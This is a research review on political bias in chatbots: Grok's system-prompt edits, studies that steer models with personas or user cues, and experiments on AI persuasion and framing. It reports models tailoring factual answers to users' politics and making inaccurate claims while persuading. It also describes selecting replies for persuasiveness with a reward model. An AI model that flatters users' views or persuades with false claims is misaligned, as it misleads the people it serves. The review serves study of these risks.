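In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction changed Grok's answers by excluding evidence, without giving it an opinion about Musk. While it was in place, Grok avoided naming either man as a leading source of misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI for changing the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin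 said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody edited Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk himself had promoted. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" but did not say who had made it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported the company's statement that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

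xAI made the next change itself. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), over the weekend of 4 July the company told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI took it offline.

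Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, instead blamed a code update late on 7 July that had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. Experts who spoke to Czopek pointed to Grok's instructions and to the X posts in its training data. All of these could have contributed, and only xAI has the records needed to tell which did.

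The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more direct test of the prompts' effect. Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's answer under the May prompt did not pick a side, but its answer under the 6 July prompt was that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

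By 11 July, when xAI added a warning not to trust the mainstream media blindly, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The test is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, though imprecisely. On 12 July, Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt without solving the problem because there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports. Three days later, xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect.

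Brookings attributes Grok's rightward shift mainly to fine-tuning. For the July changes, the Times test is better evidence because it varied the instructions. Brookings' example also fits a change of instructions at least as well as it fits fine-tuning. After Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer in the morning, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. Retraining can be quick, but editing a prompt is a simpler way to change one answer overnight.

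A later problem involved retrieval. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok 4, released on 9 July, often looked up Musk's views before answering questions, such as whether humans should colonise Mars. AiNews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that xAI apparently stopped this with a new system prompt. It is unclear whether the behaviour came from training or a hidden instruction.

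### Seven models and twelve personas

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested how far system prompts can shift other models' political answers, using seven commercial models in May 2026. The researchers wrote twelve personas, each a paragraph of beliefs addressed to the model ("You believe..."). The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially authoritarian and socially libertarian) at three levels of intensity. Each model answered 70 political quiz items ten times under each persona and ten times without one, choosing from five levels of agreement.

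Bućan and colleagues converted the answers to scales from 0 to 100 and measured how far each model moved from its usual position on a map of economic and social views. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview moved furthest, by an average of 33 points, followed by GPT-5 (31), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 (both 29), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (26) and DeepSeek V3.1 (24). A persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the result.

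The choice of persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent of either. The researchers picked personas that spanned the political range, which partly explains the high figures. The low figure for model choice is more informative, because it would have been higher if any model's scores had stayed the same across personas.

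The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target, and they got closer to the left-wing target than to the right-wing one. The larger shift therefore doesn't mean that the models were easier to move right.

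Starting positions explain less of the difference in effect between authoritarian and libertarian personas. On a separate scale for views of government, the models started at about 56, slightly on the libertarian side. The most authoritarian persona lowered their score to about 6, which is 89 per cent of the way to the end of the scale. The most libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, about two-thirds of the available distance. The models may be easier to push towards authoritarian answers, or the authoritarian persona may have had stronger wording.

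This test measures what a deployer could make a model do rather than how chatbots usually behave, since most are not instructed to answer as a hardline authoritarian. The forced-choice format may also exaggerate the shift in the models' answers. They chose the neutral option 38 per cent of the time without a persona, compared with 2 per cent under the radical left-wing persona.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

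A cue far weaker than a persona can also change a model's answers. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) told 21 models in one sentence that the user identified with the political left or right, or told them nothing. The models then rated their agreement with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. All 21 moved towards the user's side. Most leaned left when told nothing about the user, but right when told the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. Bigger models were no more or less likely to adapt.

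Language models wrote the statements, and Soares and colleagues caution that the two sides may not be equally persuasive. This casts doubt on the starting positions but less on the shifts, since every user's statements were the same. A bigger problem is that the models had to choose one of five levels of agreement, and the only other information they were given was the user's politics. Some may have used it as a cue for which answer to give.

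Timoneda's test came closer to ordinary use. Scripted users held a total of 7,500 conversations with six systems. In each, they discussed a topic, revealed their views along the way, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies, and an answer that only described both sides counted as a refusal. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

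| System | Abortion answers refused | Range of average scores across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No positions taken |

On abortion, GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users answers close to full legality and strongly conservative users a compromise. DeepSeek usually refused, but when it took a position, it could be at either end of the scale depending on the user. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. These positions were moderate on average, so Claude treated the groups unequally without simply agreeing with conservatives. Because most systems answered so rarely, only GPT-5.5's adaptation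 on abortion still holds under the least favourable assumptions about what the refused answers would have been.

All six systems readily took the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion isn't due to an inability to adapt. They also held firm on some political topics, and all six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four of the six gave almost identical answers to everyone, close to 10 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Grok scored 9.6 when it knew nothing about the user but 6.8 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated.

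Grok was also the only system that adapted its answer on gun control to a user's views on abortion, even though the user had not mentioned gun control before. Soares and colleagues found that every model adapted its answers, while Timoneda found a mixture of adaptation, refusal and consistency. Much of the difference is probably because Timoneda allowed the systems to decline to answer.

### A different political adviser for each user

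Sycophancy helps explain why one model can appear left-wing to one person and right-wing to another. In the earlier tax example, a reward gap of about half a point was enough to make one framing appear 88 per cent of the time. If the same training rewarded agreement with the user by that much, left-wing and right-wing users would each get answers that matched their politics 88 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the answers would be balanced on average, even though hardly any user would get balanced advice.

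Memory could make this effect last, because a user no longer has to reveal her politics again in each conversation. A complaint about taxes in March can affect an answer about hospitals in October, even if she has since changed her mind. If the model agrees with her and the product stores her approving reply, the model may be even more likely to agree next time.

This account of memory is still an inference. Soares and colleagues sent each question separately with no history, Timoneda studied single conversations, and Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas by hand. Bućan and colleagues also cite research that found even leading models track users' preferences unreliably across conversations, so a real product might adapt erratically.

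There is a serious case for letting chatbots adapt to their users. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single default often reflects feedback from fewer than 100 people, working under rules set by a few developers. Personalisation could respect a wider range of values and give users more control over the technology. A Catholic who asks for arguments grounded in Catholic teaching has made a choice, and a chatbot overrides that choice if it gives what its provider considers a balanced answer instead.

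This argument is weaker when the system infers users' preferences from what they say or do. Somebody who mentions going to church, for example, has not asked for conservative answers about tax. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preferences that users state from those a system infers from their behaviour, and they don't assume that users would endorse the result on reflection. They also warn that personalisation can reinforce biases, profile people without their consent and divide society. When software builds a political profile from old conversations, as Bućan and colleagues note, nobody may have deliberately written it, and the user may be unable to inspect it.

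Respect for users' choices also justifies adapting answers to their values more than it justifies adapting the facts. A user can reasonably ask a chatbot to give liberty more weight than equality. Grok's answers to climate sceptics can't be defended in the same way, because the causes of warming don't depend on who is asking. Many political questions mix facts and values, including the one about immigration and wages. A good adviser could adapt which effects it discusses and how it weighs them, while giving every user the same account of the evidence.

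### Instructions compared with training

Editing a system prompt is faster than fine-tuning a model. xAI changed Grok's political instructions on 6, 11 and 15 July 2025. The Brown University team found that fine-tuning a small model can take as little as a day, but a company still has to collect examples, test the new model and release it. Two computer scientists cited by Platformer said the system prompt was the obvious place to make changes for anyone who wanted to alter a chatbot quickly and didn't care about side effects.

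Instructions are also easier to undo than training, since deleting an added line restores the earlier prompt. A company can reverse training only if it has kept the old weights, and outsiders depend on the company choosing to do so. A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has released them publicly.

Neither prompting nor training is very reliable. In a smaller follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas with positions on economics and government but none on social issues, yet the models' social scores still varied by 32 to 62 points between personas. Stronger instructions don't always work better. In the main test, five of the seven models moved less far left on economics under the radical persona than under the next mildest one. Training can be just as unreliable. Brookings found that Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, gave conservative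 answers to almost every question, and attributed this to fine-tuning. But when the researchers repeated the questions, Arya's responses differed on 42.5 per cent of them. Training can still do things that prompts can't, such as removing a limit on which positions a model will take.

It is unclear whether changes made through prompts or through training are easier to detect. Anyone can read a published prompt, but a company can change an unpublished one for an afternoon, or for only some users, without altering the weights. A change made through training lasts longer, which gives outsiders more time to find it if they have earlier results for comparison. Timoneda compared results from Grok 3 in February 2026 with results from Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals counted as 5, the average abortion score barely changed, from 5.1 to 4.7. But Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users had averaged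 9.2, while Grok 4.3's answers no longer favoured those users' side and still accommodated conservatives. Timoneda could not establish whether xAI intended the change, and can't repeat the earlier test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy steering. Users noticed the May 2025 edit because Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. An instruction to mention wage losses before wage gains in answers about immigration would have been harder to notice.

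## Training and instructing a model to persuade

Many experiments on AI persuasion begin with a written instruction to persuade. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it was a "political persuasion expert" and should convince survey respondents of the consensus view among academic economists. They also told it to be truthful, use simple language, end most replies with a question and "attempt to be perceived as a human".

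Commercial models seldom refuse instructions to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked seven of them to argue about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In thousands of conversations, the only refusal came from Claude, which set out both sides instead. It is less clear how much such arguments change people's minds, and how much more persuasive a developer can make them through training.

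### From single messages to conversations

Early tests used single messages that people couldn't reply to. In one that Chen and colleagues cite, 24 models wrote 720 messages about American political issues, and about 26,000 people took part. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the gains shrank quickly with size, and the leading models of the time did only slightly better than models a tenth as large. Once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size no longer made a reliable difference. The leading models already wrote coherent, on-topic messages nearly every time, so making them larger seemed unlikely to make them much more persuasive.

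Tailoring messages to the reader didn't seem to make them more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found no detectable difference in effect between its tailored messages and generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring nor a back-and-forth exchange was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

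Larger experiments have since found that conversation persuades more than a single message, contradicting Argyle and colleagues' finding. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a 200-word message and others talk with the model that wrote it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues' study was smaller and could have missed a difference of this size.

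### Three experiments with 19 models

That comparison was a small part of the study, which *Science* published in December 2025. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with adults in the UK. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue and explained their view. They then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

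Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people at random to different models and persuasion strategies, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In simplified form, they estimated the persuasion effect with the regression

$$Y_i^{\text{after}} = \alpha + \tau\,T_i + \gamma\,Y_i^{\text{before}} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is person $i$'s rating, and $T_i$ is 1 for someone who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for someone in the control group. The persuasion effect is $\tau$, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the second rating. Including the first rating, with weight $\gamma$, makes the estimate more precise. The effect is an average, so 10 points could mean that everybody moved 10 points or that one person in five moved 50.

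The preprint and the published abstract give the number of participants as 76,977, which the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) rounds to nearly 77,000. That figure is the sum of the three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), but many people took part in more than one. The results come from 42,357 different people, according to a count in the paper's supplement based on accounts with the recruitment company Prolific. Random assignment keeps the comparisons fair despite the repeat participation. Participants held more than 91,000 conversations, since the first experiment had two rounds.

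### Learning from conversations that worked

The researchers took their training data from the first experiment, where they had recorded each conversation and how far the person's opinion moved. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

They also built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, so that it could take a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would be. At each turn, the chat model wrote several candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the winner:

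$$y^{*} = \underset{y_j \in \{y_1,\dots,y_k\}}{\arg\max}\; r(h, y_j)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the predicted persuasiveness of a reply, and $k$ is the number of candidate replies, which was 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. Suppose a participant objected that a new tax would hurt pensioners. One candidate might dispute the figures, another list exemptions, and a third sympathise and change the subject. The reward model would pick the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on what had persuaded earlier participants.

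The reward model only chose among finished replies and, unlike in RLHF, did not change the chat model's weights, so inspecting them would not reveal its use. The second experiment compared both methods, alone and together, with versions of the Llama models that had only ordinary chat training. The table gives their persuasion effects in percentage points.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
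|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat training only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| With the reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| With both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The reward model added 2.3 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning added 0.3, too little to distinguish from zero. One likely reason fine-tuning helped so little is that some of the most persuasive conversations involved people who were easy to persuade, and a model learns little from imitating the model's side of those conversations.

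The widely quoted gain of 51 per cent comes from the best case, in which the small model rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. On commercial models, which were already more persuasive, the reward model added an average of 0.6 points to a starting effect of 9.8, or about 6 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

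With the reward model's help, the small Llama, which could run on a good laptop, was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.5 points in the same experiment). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on large commercial models. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the small model wrote the replies but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose among them. The researchers had fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants whose opinions they had measured. A small extremist group would need similar data to train its own reward model, or a copy of someone else's.

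### Prompts, size and personal information

Changing the prompt made the small Llama more persuasive by nearly as much as the reward model did, and required almost no resources. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific ones. The most effective told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two approaches from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, lowered the effect by 0.8 points, and deep canvassing, which starts by asking about the listener's views, lowered it by 1.5.

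| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, small Llama | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The figure for computing power is a prediction from the trend across 17 models. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, where each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. It disappeared among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are thought to be larger models. When the researchers pooled all conditions, it was also about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August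 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o to post-training. The gap is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power (3.2 points). Their explanation depends on the two versions being the same size, but outsiders can only estimate the sizes, and OpenAI has not published what it changed. If the explanation is right, a company can make its chatbot considerably more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without meaning to.

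Personal information had the smallest effect. The researchers put the participant's initial rating and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender, party and trust in AI, and gave such details to the reward model. None of the three methods added more than a point. The average gain was 0.4 points, which is small enough to explain why Hackenburg and Margetts had found no significant advantage in a smaller experiment. People seem to respond to the same arguments in fairly similar ways, so tailoring adds little.

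### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than opinions of politicians. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each voter a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates, and asked about the voter's preferences before and after the conversation.

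Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a brief chat moved potential voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less. In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot supporting Trump moved people who leaned towards Harris by about 2. In Canada and Poland, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. Americans had years of exposure to Trump and probably had firmer opinions, which would explain at least some of the difference.

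The chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to be truthful. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) warned that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a chatbot without asking it to lie. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

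### Newer models and expert persuaders

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with newer models and a total of 19,145 Americans. They mainly compared the share of people who supported the chatbot's side with the share in a group that saw an unrelated video or a blank page. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with those in the *Science* study, which are average shifts on a 100-point scale.

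In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points, while a real advocacy video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 14. On the minimum wage, the effect was 14 points for the chatbots and 6 for the video, although the video figure came from an earlier study and was adjusted to fit the new sample. The conversations had a median of seven turns and took far more of people's attention than a short video. The comparison therefore shows how persuasive each format is as people normally encounter it, but not whether chatbots are more persuasive per minute than advertising.

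The second experiment, in November 2025, assigned each person a chatbot that argued against their existing view. The table shows the increase in support for the chatbot's side, in percentage points.

| Model | Average | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
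| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates are imprecise, but Claude was also the most persuasive model in the first experiment. Surprisingly, the information prompt, which Chen and colleagues had copied from Hackenburg and colleagues for the first experiment, gave no overall advantage in either. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with this prompt, falling from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so the result for GPT-5 is unlikely to be a fluke. A deployer can't assume that the best prompt for one model will work on another.

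*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

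Practice against the AI did little to help the debaters. The researchers gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who talked with Claude gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked with a canvasser.

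### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first experiment and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In one round, it had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2. They present the remaining effect as evidence of durable change. But their supplement shows that the effect of reading a single message fell only from 6.1 points to 3.0 over the same month, so conversation had lost almost all of its advantage over a single message.

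In the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments rated the issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A remaining shift of 1.9 points after one conversation with a chatbot is still notable, partly because it is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

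### Whether more claims cause more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute much of what they found to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. With the prompt asking for facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects across all the study's conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

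Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the differences in persuasion between them are causal. But the claims themselves may not be what persuaded people, since a prompt that asks for evidence can also make replies longer, more confident or better organised. The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but with so few prompts the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

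The number of claims alone doesn't explain the reward model's results. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have produced a gain of about 0.35 points, but the gain was 2.3. The first few claims in a conversation may matter more than later ones, which would explain some of the difference. The reward model was probably also selecting for something besides the number of claims, such as whether they answered the person's objection.

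Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by telling some chatbots not to use facts, which made them much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that this instruction may make a model worse at conversation generally, so the drop in persuasiveness can't be attributed to the missing facts alone.

The best test so far is in the 2026 study of expert persuaders, where Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made one version of the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 almost instantly. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of the strength of the arguments each fell by about 12 points, almost twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or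 how well understood they felt.

This shows that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It doesn't fully separate the effect of claims from that of words, since the limit reduced both. When the researchers included both in one analysis, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. With about 25 fewer claims, persuasion fell by 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim, which suggests that extra claims add less once a conversation already has many.

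Chen and colleagues, however, had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and found no link between persuasion and the use of named sources and numbers. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest link. These ratings are weak evidence against the idea that including more claims makes a model more persuasive, because they measured how prominent the evidence was and did not count claims. A chatbot may also suggest calling a representative because the person has already been persuaded. The drop in GPT-5's persuasive effect under the information prompt is stronger evidence, since that comparison was randomised. Including more claims probably does help a model persuade, but instructing it to do so can weaken something else that made it persuasive.

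### Accuracy and false claims

The number of claims matters more if many of them are wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average score was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62 per cent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. The reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by only 2 points.

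These figures depend on an automated fact-checker. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but the professionals checked only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 GPT-4o. The researchers had picked those messages to cover the full range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation. The automated checker may have been less reliable on the denser messages of other models. Such errors could exaggerate or hide part of the trade-off, though they would have to be large to produce a 16-point gap.

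Falsehood could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of making more claims. The researchers tested this by telling the larger Llama to use fabricated information. Its effect fell by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. They took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A comparison across all the conditions is more useful. Those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account.

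According to a Science News subheading, AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". The 2026 experiments support a version of this. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. Participants were also very poor at noticing the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Training that rewards only persuasion therefore doesn't favor true claims over false ones, and a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes is likely to run short of well-supported ones.

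Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that should have been the most persuasive, then checked how far those participants' views had shifted. The average effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 per cent were inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation in the study.

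Persuasion doesn't always require a loss of accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The *Science* study's reward model selected replies for persuasiveness alone, but a developer could have a second program check the candidate replies for accuracy first.

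## Influence from chatbots that are not asked to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are not asking it to argue for a view. They may want it to explain a policy, summarize a long article or help finish a paragraph. A politically biased model can still affect their opinions through the facts it selects, the way it frames them, the advice it gives and the words it suggests.

### Selecting the facts

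The 5-point shift that Aldahoul and colleagues measured came from ordinary conversations of this kind. In early 2025 they asked 1,500 people recruited online four policy questions each, and randomly decided for each question whether a chat box appeared beside it. The chat box ran a model whose answers on that topic were already extreme, so the researchers did not need to bias it. About two-thirds of the messages asked for information, 15 per cent argued with the chatbot, and only 3.5 per cent asked for its opinion. Respondents still became more likely to give the model's own answer, by 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing.

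Part of this shift might have happened even if the models had no slant. Thinking for longer, or learning the basic facts about a policy, can change an answer. People with a chat box had to spend at least three minutes on the question, while the others took a median of 16 seconds, and no group talked with a politically moderate model for comparison. Respondents who asked more questions shifted more, by about 1.2 points per question, but they chose how many to ask, and curious people may change their minds more easily.

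*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) isolates the effect of the choice of facts better, because everyone in the experiment used an AI search tool and only its content and tone differed. For each participant, the search results either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before, so the choice of facts probably matters most on topics that users know little about.

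### Framing accurate facts

A deployer can slant a chatbot's language as well as its sources. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes a fact-checking chatbot, built on GPT-5.1, that searched only news sites with a chosen political leaning. Its system prompt also slanted how it presented what it found.

Framing can influence readers' opinions even when every statement is true. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Each person read summaries from Wikipedia or one of three types written by GPT-4o. For the default type, the researchers told the model only that it was a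 historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The default summaries moved opinion by about 2.5 per cent of the scale's range, roughly half as much as the deliberately liberal ones.

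The default result matters most, since nobody had asked for a slant, but it is also the least certain. When Shu and colleagues divided readers by ideology, the default summaries had no detectable effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. This could be because smaller groups give less precise estimates, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in any of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with a real effect overall. The evidence for the liberal summaries is stronger, as they moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summaries moved only conservatives, and there was strong evidence that they had no effect on liberals.

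The experiment also uses Wikipedia as its benchmark. Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, so the experiment measures how GPT-4o differs from it but doesn't show which is fairer. The experiment covered only two events, but Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o framed many similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

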